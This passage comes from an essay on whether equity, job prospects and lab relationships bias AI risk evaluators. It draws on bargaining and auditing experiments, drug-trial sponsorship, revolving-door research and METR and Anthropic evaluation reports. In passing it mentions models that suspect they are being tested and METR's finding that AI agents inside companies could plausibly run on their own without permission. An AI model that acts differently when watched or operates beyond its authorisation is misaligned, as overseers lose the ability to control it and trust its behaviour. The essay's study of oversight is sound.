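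These experiments don't settle whether cash pay would turn an employee into an outsider. An evaluator on a cash contract still works in the same building, reports to the same managers and uses the same internal chat. The difference in pay is small compared with the gap between an Australian and a foreigner, and colleagues may not even know about it. The research is a more serious warning for plans to bring in evaluators employed by someone else. Those people would be outsiders in every respect, and a lab that relies on them would need rules requiring it to act on what they find.

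The main reply to the shared-loss argument relies on such rules. Another commenter on *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* called the argument backwards. Ideally, the commenter said, an evaluator estimates the risk objectively and the company then takes actions it chose in advance. On this view, the risk management process is broken if the company's response depends on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much the warning cost her.

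The commenter who had raised the objection agreed with all of this, but did not expect labs to have a process that works, and added that choosing the right actions in advance is tricky. Both points seem right. A lab can commit in writing not to release a model that exceeds some threshold on a test of dangerous skills. Specifying how to respond to an ambiguous result is much harder, for example when a model passes a test but suspected it was being tested. Colleagues will then ask whether they trust the judgement of the person who interprets the result.

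Whether equity helps on balance depends on the chance that the evaluator raises the alarm when a danger is real (*a*) and the chance that the company acts on the alarm (*h*). The company avoids the danger with probability *a* × *h*. Equity may lower *a* but raise *h*.

As an invented example, suppose an evaluator paid in cash raises the alarm about 90% of dangers and the company listens to 60% of her warnings, so it avoids 54% of dangers. If holding shares means she raises the alarm about only 80% of dangers, the company would have to listen to at least 67.5% of her warnings to do as well. That modest improvement might happen. But if shares cut her rate to 60%, the company would have to listen to 90% of her warnings.

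No one has good estimates of either number for an AI lab. People inside a lab can remember warnings that managers ignored, and may know whether the person who raised them held equity, but they can't count the warnings that nobody gave. They will therefore tend to see the benefits of equity more clearly than its drawbacks.

The commenter who stated the objection still thought AI companies should ideally pay risk evaluators in cash, given how those companies actually are. The commenter thought the case for ordinary equity would be pretty good if every evaluator were incorruptible and wholly altruistic. Even then, an evaluator's sharing in the loss might impress her colleagues less, because they would know she did not care about the money.

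### What the public makes of a stake

Outside the company, shares are more likely to count against the researcher giving the warning. The reader who proposed the "same boat" speech thought it would work only on colleagues, because outsiders struggle to tell what is in a company's interest. Many assume that talk of extinction is good for business. Huamani (2026) reported in *Gambling with our lives* that when AI companies describe their technology as a threat to humanity, sceptics have seen this as a way to make the products seem all-powerful. Such sceptics would see a warning from a researcher with shares as advertising.

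Jacob Coxon answered that suspicion after he resigned from Anthropic in September. He told Axios that he had left before any of his equity vested, so he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He was assuming that a warning raises the company's value, whereas Scholl assumed that it lowers it. They were probably thinking of different kinds of warning. General talk about how powerful AI will become may attract investors, but a finding that keeps a particular model off the market is more likely to deter them.

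Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, as Huamani noted, and he did not give the interview about his equity until the following day, so giving up the shares does not explain why people listened to him. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared that reach with the 6.1 million views of a very similar post by Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024. He attributed much of the difference to growing public hostility to data centres and to the way repetition alone can make people believe a claim. He cautioned that the size of the audience does not make Coxon more credible than earlier critics. Coxon also had a financial interest in the industry through his OpenAI equity.

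Several people who stayed at Anthropic backed Coxon. Lichtenberg reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two other safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, echoed Coxon's account. Two months earlier, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders, who have some of the largest stakes in the company.

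If Hubinger, Marks and Benton hold shares, as most Anthropic staff do, their decision to speak up shortly before a listing that would set the share price is real evidence that equity does not silence people. It is weaker evidence about how equity affects risk evaluation. A slowdown that applied to every lab would barely weaken Anthropic's position against its competitors, and a general statement about extinction does not delay a product. An evaluator, by contrast, may have to report a finding that holds back her own company's model while its rivals carry on. It is also impossible to know how many employees agreed with Coxon but kept quiet.

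The case for declining shares is stronger for someone who may have to persuade the public or a government than for most staff. One reader of Carlsmith's post cared more about whether Carlsmith refused equity than whether Thomas did, guessing that being visibly free of conflicts might one day matter for Carlsmith. Thomas agreed that this reason was stronger for Carlsmith and thought it plausible that Carlsmith should have avoided equity because of it, but doubted that doing so would much improve Carlsmith's thinking. Carlsmith was more concerned with whether a bias existed than with how his position looked.

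Thomas once considered giving up all of the equity so that outsiders could see that at least one employee was not biased by owning shares. A lab could arrange that cheaply by offering a few senior safety staff who brief governments and the press cash of equal value in place of equity. The researchers who run the tests would still own shares unless the lab made them the same offer.

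## Does a stake change judgement without its holder noticing?

Money can affect a researcher's work in three ways, of which Carlsmith named the first two:

1. Deliberate shading: she believes a model is dangerous but reports that it is probably fine.
2. Unnoticed bias: she reads ambiguous results more generously than she would have without the shares, and honestly reports that the model is fine.
3. Choice of questions: she judges every result fairly but tends to run tests that are unlikely to turn up anything awkward.

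If people deliberately shade their judgements, what they say in public should differ from what they say in private when accuracy is rewarded. If their private answers lean the same way as their public ones, they probably believe them. To show that a stake caused the lean, an experimenter has to assign stakes at random and give everyone the same evidence, because people may otherwise have chosen jobs that matched their existing optimism. A biased choice of questions can't be seen in any single answer, so finding it means comparing the studies that people with and without a stake run, and the ones they drop.

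### One case file, two sides

In the best-known experiment on unnoticed bias, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, 1995) gave pairs of people the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One person in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each guessed what a judge who had read the same file awarded, and earned a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000 of the true figure, $30,560. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree a settlement. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money, and each five minutes without a deal cost both sides $5,000 in legal fees (Autor, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, 2006).

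*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports an experiment that varied only when people learned which side they were on. Some learned before reading the case file, and others after reading it and making their guesses. Those who learned late showed no self-serving bias and settled more easily. Across the early experiments with this case, people playing the motorcyclist predicted an award almost twice as large, on average, as people playing the driver did.

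Both groups later bargained for the same money, so the bias seems to arise while people read, when they already know which answer would suit them. Autor's notes explain the design on the grounds that it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate later. A lab evaluator always knows who employs her, but she could at least write down what each possible result would mean before she sees any results.

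The finding has held up only partly. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. People who knew their role before reading again settled less often, and how they weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole difference. But the effect was much smaller than in 1995, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data shifted most of the weight towards no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner call the replication successful, but that seems generous. The original figures are probably too high.

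A larger experiment found a clear bias with no money involved. In *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) had 391 law students take part in a mock Supreme Court case on insider trading, with roles assigned at random or nearly so. Afterwards, half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 40% of those who had played a justice and a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant. In most semesters the students had known their roles for 40 minutes or less, and those who had known theirs for five days were no more biased.

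Spamann points out that a 30-point gap is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias. Among evaluators, too, an average effect might come from a badly affected minority, and nobody would know in advance who they were.

### Valuing a company for one side

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports the experiments closest to the dispute over pay. In the first experiment, 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm read five problems to which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company in question had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others, and experience made no difference.

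An eight-point gap is modest, but these auditors had reason to watch for bias. All had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

The second experiment used real money. Its 112 participants, from the Pittsburgh area, were put in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same material about a company that was for sale. The agents advised their clients, then gave the experimenters a valuation that the clients never saw. An agent earned an extra $3 if this private valuation was within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. Sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. If the agents had only been slanting their advice to clients, their private valuations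 should have been much closer together.

Moore and colleagues also varied how the agents were paid. Some received a flat $9, while others received $3 plus either a share of their client's success or whatever the client chose to award them afterwards, up to $10. The pay scheme changed what agents did in public but made no significant difference to their private valuations. Agents whose client chose their bonus endorsed the client's valuation outright only 17% of the time, compared with about half the time for the others, and most of the changes they proposed would have moved the price further in the client's favour.

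That result raises a doubt about Adam Scholl's proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash, because the agents on a flat fee resemble his cash-paid evaluators and still leaned towards their clients. It also gives some support to Thomas's view that a person's surroundings matter more than her shares.

I would not read it as showing that money has no effect on belief, though, because the test of pay was weak. 

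Each scheme had fewer than 20 agents, so only a very large effect would have stood out. The sums were also tiny, since a $5 million change in the sale price was worth $2.50 to an agent who shared in the outcome. The researcher in the earlier example had $11.3 million in shares.

Money might also work indirectly, by making a person want one side to win. In experiments by Engel and Glockner (2014), reported in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, people investigated a cheating case for either the university or the student and were told to be objective. The more strongly they wanted their side to win, the more their judgements favoured it. Shares give an evaluator a reason to want her company to win. But the link could also run the other way, because people may want a side to win once they believe its case.

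In their third experiment, Moore and colleagues paid every agent a flat $9 and varied how well agents knew their clients. Some never met their clients, some sat beside them but exchanged only paperwork, and some chatted with them for a few minutes first. The agents again leaned towards their clients, and closeness made no significant difference. Those who never met their clients leaned by $1.4 million on average and the rest by $3.5 million, but with 56 agents the difference could be due to chance.

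### What people know about their own bias

Moore and colleagues asked the agents how much their role had shifted their private valuations. The last column of the table shows the sum of the shifts reported by the two groups of agents.

| What the experimenters varied | Sellers' agents | Buyers' agents | Gap | Gap the agents admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $17.6 million | $9.8 million | $7.8 million | $1.0 million |
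| Closeness to the client | $16.5 million | $11.3 million | $5.2 million | $1.75 million |

The agents knew that their role had affected them but accounted for only about an eighth of the gap in one experiment and a third in another. They also overestimated their own accuracy. In the third experiment, 57% bet that their figure was within $1.5 million of the experts', and 25% were right.

Thomas was confident that equity was a "tiny tiny fraction" of the pressures at work. That may be correct, but people in these experiments were just as sincere and underestimated the effect several times over. Moore and colleagues argue that tougher penalties, such as those in America's Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, assume that professionals can choose to be objective. The threat of prison may stop an auditor from lying, but it can't help her correct a bias she doesn't know she has.

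### Rewards, warnings and counterarguments

Rewards for accuracy did not remove the bias in either the accident case or the company valuation. They may have reduced it, but neither experiment had a comparison group without the reward to test this. The bonuses were also small, at $1 or $3.

Warnings have done little to reduce the bias. Spamann reminded a random half of the students in two semesters that they had been advocates and should now answer as a "neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points among those who saw the reminder and 31 among those who did not. The margin of error on the first figure was also 26 points, so the reminder could still be useful. In earlier work with the accident case, telling people about the bias had no effect on its size. They expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

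One remedy that did work was having people list the weaknesses of their own side. Babcock and colleagues gave the accident case to 98 MBA students and asked half of them to do this before guessing the judge's award. The average gap between opposing guesses was $21,783 in pairs who made no list and $4,676 in pairs who did, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. Of the pairs who made lists, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others.

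The instructions also told people that the judge's ruling often turns out worse for their side than they expect, so someone could look unbiased just by adjusting her guess, without thinking about a single weakness in her case. Still, the remedy would take little effort for a lab to try. Before approving a release, an evaluator could write out the best case that the model is dangerous, and a colleague could check whether the final report addresses it.

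### Drug trials and stock options

Experiments can show cause, but they use small sums and short tasks. In medicine the sums are large and careers last decades, and researchers have compared thousands of trials by who paid for them. The main review is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence. The 2017 version covers 75 papers, which together compare more than 8,000 trials by the count in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Trials sponsored by a product's manufacturer were more likely to favour that product. The 2012 version found them 1.32 times as likely to do so, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* (Probst, Grummich and colleagues, 2014). So if 50% of independent trials favoured a drug,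 about 66% of sponsored ones would.

The link between industry sponsorship and research outcomes is not uniform. Probst and colleagues found that studies of surgery were almost evenly split on whether it exists in that field. Cochrane Primary Care Group's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that 19 of the papers in the 2017 review reported the size of the benefit that trials found, but their results varied too much to combine.

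Standard checks for flawed methods could not explain why sponsored trials had better results, which makes the choice of questions a likely explanation. A company can run a flawless trial that compares its drug with a weak alternative and measures the outcome on which the drug does best. TranspariMED (2017), a group that campaigns for open trial results, reports that the Cochrane reviewers included the framing of questions and selective reporting among the ways sponsors influence outcomes.

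Companies may also fund the drugs most likely to work, in which case sponsored trials would do better even if everyone involved were fair. Newer figures can't rule this out either. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry funded alone and 80% of those it funded with others. Results favoured the sponsor in 93% of trials where only the company's own analysts handled the data and 87% of the rest, a difference that could be chance, so who analysed the data may have mattered less than who set up the trial.

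*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, showed larger benefits in animal studies that companies did not sponsor. Yet 18 of the 19 sponsored papers drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others. It is hard to explain weaker results and more favourable conclusions by saying that companies back better drugs. The pattern is consistent with either deliberate slanting or unnoticed bias, though the difference in conclusions is only borderline significant.

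These studies all compare sponsors, whose money reaches researchers as grants, salary and future contracts more often than as shares. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines stock options at American companies that had misreported their finances. These companies granted ordinary employees more options while they were misreporting than they did in other years, and more than similar companies did. Among the companies that misreported, those that granted more options were less likely to face a whistle-blower's allegation.

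That pattern fits the idea that options buy silence, but the companies chose whom to pay and how much, and managers who are generous with options may also run happier workplaces or hide fraud better. An employee who knows about a fraud and says nothing has also made a deliberate choice. The study therefore supports the worry that an evaluator with shares will withhold a finding, but it provides little evidence on whether the shares would stop her from noticing the problem.

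### A survey of sixteen people

There is little evidence from inside AI labs. One of the more detailed cases is a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report, where it argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of such skills had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

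Five of the 16 participants at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic asked them what they meant, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026), in its original review, called Anthropic's summary a significant issue.

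The updated version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), lists other problems. The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so someone who put the risk at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. One table covered capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, and this wording may have nudged people towards a low answer. METR saw no reason to think anyone was strongly pressured in the follow-up conversations, but it had only summaries of them. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though the review was published without redactions. METR agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the risk report.

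Following up only the worrying answers can distort a result even when everybody is honest. Suppose that four of the 16 think the model meets the threshold, and that one person in four misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. On average, three of those four and three of the other twelve will answer yes. If the company then contacts those six and corrects the mistakes, three yes answers will remain. The correct count is four, but the company never contacts the person who answered no by mistake.

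The survey can't isolate the effect of equity because it had no comparison group without shares. The same procedure would have produced the same distortion even if Anthropic had paid everyone in cash. It is also unclear which answer would have helped the share price, since a model that can replace researchers is both an impressive product and a reason for costly precautions. Five people gave the less reassuring answer the first time, whatever shares they held.

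### One researcher's account

Fabien Roger left Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to join a safety team at Anthropic. When he announced the move, one reader called it a mistake and advised him at least to "somehow divest" from his Anthropic equity, which the reader expected to have a large effect on his thinking. Another vaguely agreed and asked him to keep watching for such effects in himself and others and to report what he saw.

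A third reader was more worried about a change in standards. Roger had said that his decision to stay would depend mainly on whether he could do better or more influential safety research at Anthropic. The reader replied that his idea of good research might drift towards the kind that Anthropic does, and urged him to write down beforehand what he thought good research looked like, which scientists call pre-registration. This would not stop his views from changing, but he could later check whether they had changed instead of relying on a vague sense that he had always held them. Roger said he had a long private document that he had shared with people he trusted.

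In a retrospective about a year after the move, Roger wrote that he had greatly overestimated how much easier a company would make experiments that a well-funded nonprofit could also run. He thought Redwood's way of thinking about the future was still better than forecasts based on the present situation at AI companies. But he had underestimated how useful the company's internal data would be, and he now understood its leaders' views much better. He called his output relatively low and blamed this largely on not finding projects with good enough core ideas. He decided to stay at Anthropic while working more closely with two researchers at Redwood.

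These criticisms are evidence against the crudest version of the worry, that new employees soon stop seeing their employer's faults. They are little evidence against a subtler bias. The retrospective does not mention equity, and he could have written it in good faith even if his standards had shifted without his noticing. This makes his decision to stay hard to assess. He had planned to judge the move by the quality of his research, and he stayed after a year of low output. That may well have been right, since output is a poor measure of quality and he expected the data to help. If he had published a standard before the move, readers could have checked his decision against it.

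### How far the results apply to safety researchers

One reason to think these results carry over to AI safety is that Moore and colleagues chose accounting problems that the rules did not settle, and an evaluator who has to interpret a model's odd behaviour is in much the same position. Expertise doesn't seem to protect people. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American attorneys to predict the outcomes of their own cases, and on the whole they were overconfident. In *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995), only people playing a role they knew well from experience were too optimistic. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals can become compromised without realising it.

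Safety researchers may be worse placed than lawyers to discover their own misjudgements. A lawyer eventually hears the verdict, but an evaluator who wrongly approves a model may never find out, because most dangerous models will probably not cause a disaster in any given year.

The best reason for doubt is that the experiments mostly assigned people a side and asked them to argue for it, whereas a safety researcher's job is to find problems. If a role can bias a law student within 40 minutes, then years of looking for dangers might bias a researcher towards finding them, while her shares would bias her against it. The two biases could partly cancel out, but it would be reckless to rely on that. An evaluator whose managers treat her as the person who gets models approved is in a different position, even if she has the same title and pay.

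I think that being on a side probably biases people without their noticing, and that there is very little evidence on how much a large shareholding adds to that bias. The proposal to pay evaluators in cash is therefore a reasonable precaution, but they would still work for the company whose models they judge.

A study could separate the two. The organisers would collect 40 records of tests on AI models whose later behaviour they already know, and remove anything that identifies the developer. Evaluators at several labs would read all 40. For each record, a random label would say that the model came from the evaluator's own company or from a competitor, and everyone would agree beforehand that some labels might be false. The evaluator would then do three things:

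- estimate in private the chance that the model went on to misbehave, with a large bonus for accuracy
- write a recommendation for her managers
- choose three follow-up tests from a list of ten.

If a researcher gives lower private estimates when the label names her own company, she is biased without noticing it. If her recommendations are more favourable than her private estimates, she is slanting what she reports. If she picks gentler tests for her own company's models, her choice of tests is biased.

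To find out how much of this is due to shares, the labs would need to vary pay at random. They could offer new evaluators a lottery in which half receive cash of equal value instead of equity. If the cash group favours its own company just as much, Scholl's proposal would achieve little by itself. With a single score for each person, detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation would take about 250 people in each group, which is more evaluators than one lab is likely to hire in a year. Averaging 40 judgements per person would reduce that number, but several labs would probably still need to take part. They should also repeat the test after a year or two, because shares that have risen fivefold may affect people in a way that a new grant does not.

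## Does the prospect of a lab job affect judgement before the move?

Suppose a researcher at METR owns no shares in the companies she assesses but plans to apply for a job at one of them next year. If she writes a report that embarrasses that company, she could lose the job and the equity that comes with it. Her conflict of interest can therefore begin before anyone at a lab has spoken to her. Scholl's proposal would not help, because a lab job that paid the same amount in cash would be about as attractive.

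The same ambition could also make her a tougher critic. Labs employ safety researchers to find faults in models, and someone who has already found a serious one has a strong application.

Economists call the movement of staff between watchdogs and the industries they watch the "revolving door", and they have two accounts of how the prospect of an industry job affects the judgement of watchdog staff. In the capture account, staff go easy on a possible future employer because they hope for a job in return. In the human-capital account, companies hire watchdog staff for their expertise, so staff who hope to be hired work harder and judge more accurately to show that they have it.

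### Analysts who joined companies they had rated

Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and their analysts often leave to work for companies they have rated. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, tested whether those analysts had rated their future employers generously before leaving. Because a company may deserve a high rating, they compared the analyst's ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same company and looked at how the gap changed before the analyst left.

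Suppose an analyst and a rival agency give a company the same grade. A year later, shortly before she joins the company, her grade is two steps higher than the rival's. If her grades for other companies still match the rival's, she has probably not become more generous in general, and the higher grade looks like a favour.

Cornaggia and colleagues found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before switching jobs, and found no evidence that they inflated anyone else's. Market-based measures of the companies' credit quality indicated that the inflated ratings had also become less informative. This suggests that the analysts weren't rating these companies higher because they understood them better, since better understanding should have made the ratings more informative. But they may have sincerely, if mistakenly, come to admire the companies and wanted to work there for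 that reason.

Lourie's *The Revolving-Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (2014) found something similar among stock analysts who joined a company they covered. Before the move, they became more optimistic about that company and more pessimistic about others.

Tabakovic and Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more generous to other firms near those firms, according to Kempf (2017), in a draft of *The Job Rating Game*. A likely explanation is that people who want to live in a certain place have reason to please every employer there, whereas a bargain with one employer would not explain the generosity to its neighbours. AI safety researchers have a similar reason, because several of the labs are in or near San Francisco.

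### Analysts and lawyers who moved for their skill

Kempf's own study followed 245 Moody's analysts who rated 24,406 securities between 2000 and 2009. The securities were bundles of loans, such as mortgages, which investment banks arranged and sold. About 27% of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank that arranged deals rated by Moody's, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated personally. A separate team at Moody's made any later corrections to a rating, so Kempf could measure an analyst's error by the size of those corrections.

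More accurate analysts were more likely to get the bank jobs. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf 2019), which summarises the final version of the study, reports that an analyst one standard deviation more accurate than the average colleague rating similar products was 78% more likely to be hired. Their chance of being hired in any given period was 5.5 percentage points higher than the base of about 7%. The result held when Kempf measured accuracy by investors' eventual losses, which nobody at Moody's could influence.

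Banks might have hired the ablest analysts, who would have been accurate anyway. To find out whether the prospect of a job made people work harder, Kempf looked for changes in an analyst's chances that were unrelated to the analyst's ability. She used a sudden change in banks' demand for staff and the departure of colleagues who had started at Moody's in the same year but rated different securities. By either method, a one standard deviation increase in the chance of a bank job improved accuracy by 38% to 44%. These estimates are valid only if neither event affected accuracy in some other way, and a colleague's departure could, for instance, also improve the promotion chances of those who stay.

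The 2017 draft explains the effect with a small model. An analyst's measured performance is

*y* = *αe* + *ε*

where *α* is her ability, *e* is her effort and *ε* is measurement error. The bank hires her if *y* exceeds some standard. She works harder until the cost of a little more effort equals

*p*′(*e*) × Δ*EU*

where *p*′(*e*) is how much that effort raises her chance of being hired, and Δ*EU* is how much better off the new job would make her over her lifetime. A large pay gap therefore strengthens the incentive. Noisy measurement usually weakens it, because the bank can't easily tell good work from luck.

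Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, show a similar pattern. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms. The study measured how tough enforcement was by the damages collected, whether prosecutors also brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

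As a group, the lawyers who left for private firms differed little from the rest, except that they won larger damages in cases that involved damages. The result was clearer for those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. For each additional case in the sample that the future employer had defended, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely and a charge against the chief executive was 7.4% more likely. These firms presumably valued experience of SEC cases the most, so the human-capital account predicts this result.

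Ability could explain part of it, though deHaan and colleagues controlled for the lawyers' experience and whether they attended an Ivy League law school. They also found some signs of capture. Enforcement was weaker on some measures when lawyers bound for specialist firms worked close to senior officials in Washington or later joined firms with many former SEC staff.

### Why the results differ

Kempf suggests in a draft that the answer depends on whether the future employer was the party being judged. Studies tend to find capture when they look only at people who had dealt directly with their next employer, but tend to find that toughness or accuracy helped people's careers when they count everyone who left for the industry. The SEC lawyers fit this pattern well because they moved to law firms that defended the accused companies, not to the companies themselves. A law firm may get more business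 when the SEC is aggressive.

Both effects appear among Kempf's analysts. Optimism did not improve an analyst's chances of a bank job in general, but optimism about one bank's deals improved her chances at that bank. According to the economics site ProMarket's report on an earlier draft, analysts also became less accurate about their future employers' securities in their last year at Moody's. Capture did not dominate overall because analysts were almost four times as likely to be hired by a bank whose products they were not rating at the time.

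The encouraging result for SEC lawyers has a large gap. The SEC does not name companies it investigated but chose not to charge, so deHaan and colleagues could not see whether lawyers dropped cases to please a future employer. They checked indirectly by looking at cases with heavy press coverage, which lawyers probably have less freedom to drop. Any leniency in those cases should show up as weaker enforcement, but it did not. This is somewhat reassuring, but an evaluator could do the equivalent of dropping a case by never running an awkward test.

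Research on bank regulators raises a third possibility. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) found that flows of staff between regulators and banks did not fit the theory that regulators trade favours for jobs. It proposed "regulatory schooling" instead, in which regulators may favour complicated rules because banks will pay for people who understand them. An AI evaluator might likewise press labs to adopt the tests she knows how to run. This bias differs from leniency, and it could make assessments longer without making them better.

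### Evaluators and the labs that might hire them

An evaluator is more like an analyst rating her next employer than like an SEC lawyer. In early 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, so anyone who worked on all of it judged four of the companies most likely to offer her a lab job. She would have very few other frontier labs to choose from, whereas a Moody's analyst could choose from many banks she was not rating.

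METR has no equity to offer, so the expected benefit of moving to a frontier lab can be very large for a researcher who cares about money. A large expected benefit would strengthen the researcher's incentive to behave in whatever way the labs reward.

Labs probably reward some kinds of findings more than others. If an evaluator discovers a prompt that makes a model explain how to build a weapon, the lab's engineers can confirm the flaw in minutes and fix it, so she has shown skill and helped the company. But if she concludes that the company's safeguards would fail against a more capable model, nobody can check that quickly, and the finding may delay the company by months. In Kempf's terms, measurement error is small for the first finding and large for the second. The hope of a job may therefore make evaluators better at finding specific flaws and more cautious about broad verdicts on whether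 a company is safe.

No one seems to have tested this. Cornaggia and colleagues' method would need two independent organisations to assess the same models repeatedly, and enough evaluators to leave for the labs afterwards. There are probably too few of either at present.

### METR's need for good relations with companies

Personal ambition is easy to confuse with pressure on the whole organisation, which METR has described unusually frankly. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR examined whether AI agents used inside the four companies could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could have done so on a small scale, but could not have made the operation hard to shut down.

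METR wrote that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected both the design of the exercise and some judgement calls:

- Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its private information.
- METR set a fairly high bar for objecting when companies wanted information removed.
- In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment.
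- It tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Careful authors leave out weak and marginal claims anyway, but it is harder to know whether METR would have dropped a flattering claim of the same quality as quickly. The companies could not veto the final report, an improvement on earlier arrangements, and METR stands by its conclusions. One reader of the summary still thought the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

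METR would face this pressure even if all its staff had ruled out joining a lab, because it can test unreleased models only if the companies give it access. Barnes, METR's founder, has said that the organisation is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", citing free access to models as one example. Apollo Research, which also evaluates models, generally asks the companies to pay for the work, so it depends on them for income as well as access.

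Career hopes vary between employees, and an employer may not know about them. They also require a different remedy from METR's dependence on labs for access. A law requiring labs to admit outside evaluators would remove much of the pressure on METR, but its staff could still want lab jobs. If staff had to wait before taking a lab job, they would be less tempted, but METR would be just as dependent on access.

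It can be hard to tell whether an evaluator softened a paragraph to improve her chances of a lab job or to protect METR's access. Even if the job is her reason, she can tell her manager, and herself, that she is protecting access, and the manager may well agree with the change.

### Rules on job talks and waiting periods

The nonprofits have published little on either subject. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone considered to have a financial interest in a company from taking part in an evaluation of it. A job offer with shares could count, but the norms do not mention talks about a job or set a waiting period. METR promises in a short public statement to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. The statement does not mention talks about a job either, though METR also has a longer policy.

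Public institutes have firmer rules because their staff work for governments. A federal criminal law generally bars American officials from working on a matter that affects the finances of an organisation they are negotiating a job with. This covers federal employees at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. In Britain, the Business Appointment Rules can make civil servants, including those at the AI Security Institute, wait before taking certain outside jobs.

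Auditors face a more specific rule under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the SEC rules that implement it. An accounting firm may not audit a public company if someone who now oversees the company's financial reporting, such as its finance chief, worked on the firm's audit of the company less than a year before the new audit began. The rule exempts most people who spent ten hours or less on the earlier audit, and it does not cover jobs at the client outside financial reporting. The American accounting profession's code of conduct also requires an auditor who is seeking a job with a client, or has an offer from one, to tell her firm and stop working on that client's audit.

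If AI evaluation copied the audit rule, METR could not assess a lab whose head of safety testing had recently worked on METR's assessment of it. A lab could then disqualify an evaluator it disliked by hiring one of the evaluator's staff who had worked on the assessment for that job. A company could in principle do the same to an auditor, but a large company can usually find another auditor, whereas there are few competent AI evaluators.

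Putting the restriction on the individual would be safer, but that is difficult in California, where METR is based. State law voids nearly every contract that stops an employee from taking a job elsewhere. A compulsory waiting period would probably need new legislation. Until then, METR could ask for a voluntary promise or pay people extra for waiting.

Waiting would also be expensive. In the earlier illustration, a researcher at a lab received about $567,000 a year in equity. If one METR researcher in four moved to a lab, and each gave up a year of equity by waiting, the average cost per METR recruit would be about $142,000. Barnes has said that the labs' rising pay already makes it harder for METR to hire. Kempf warns that a broad ban would also weaken analysts' incentive to do accurate work, and prefers a ban limited to companies the analyst has recently rated. For someone who worked on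 METR's four-company report, though, even the limited ban would rule out most of the field.

The SEC has a lighter restriction that limits what former staff do in the new job. Former employees may not represent clients before the agency on matters they worked on substantially. Senior officials may not appear before it at all for a year, although the watchdog POGO points out that they can still advise their new colleagues behind the scenes. A lab could easily adopt a similar rule by agreeing not to use a former METR employee in its dealings with METR for a year. This would protect METR from pressure from a former colleague, but would do almost nothing to prevent leniency before the move.

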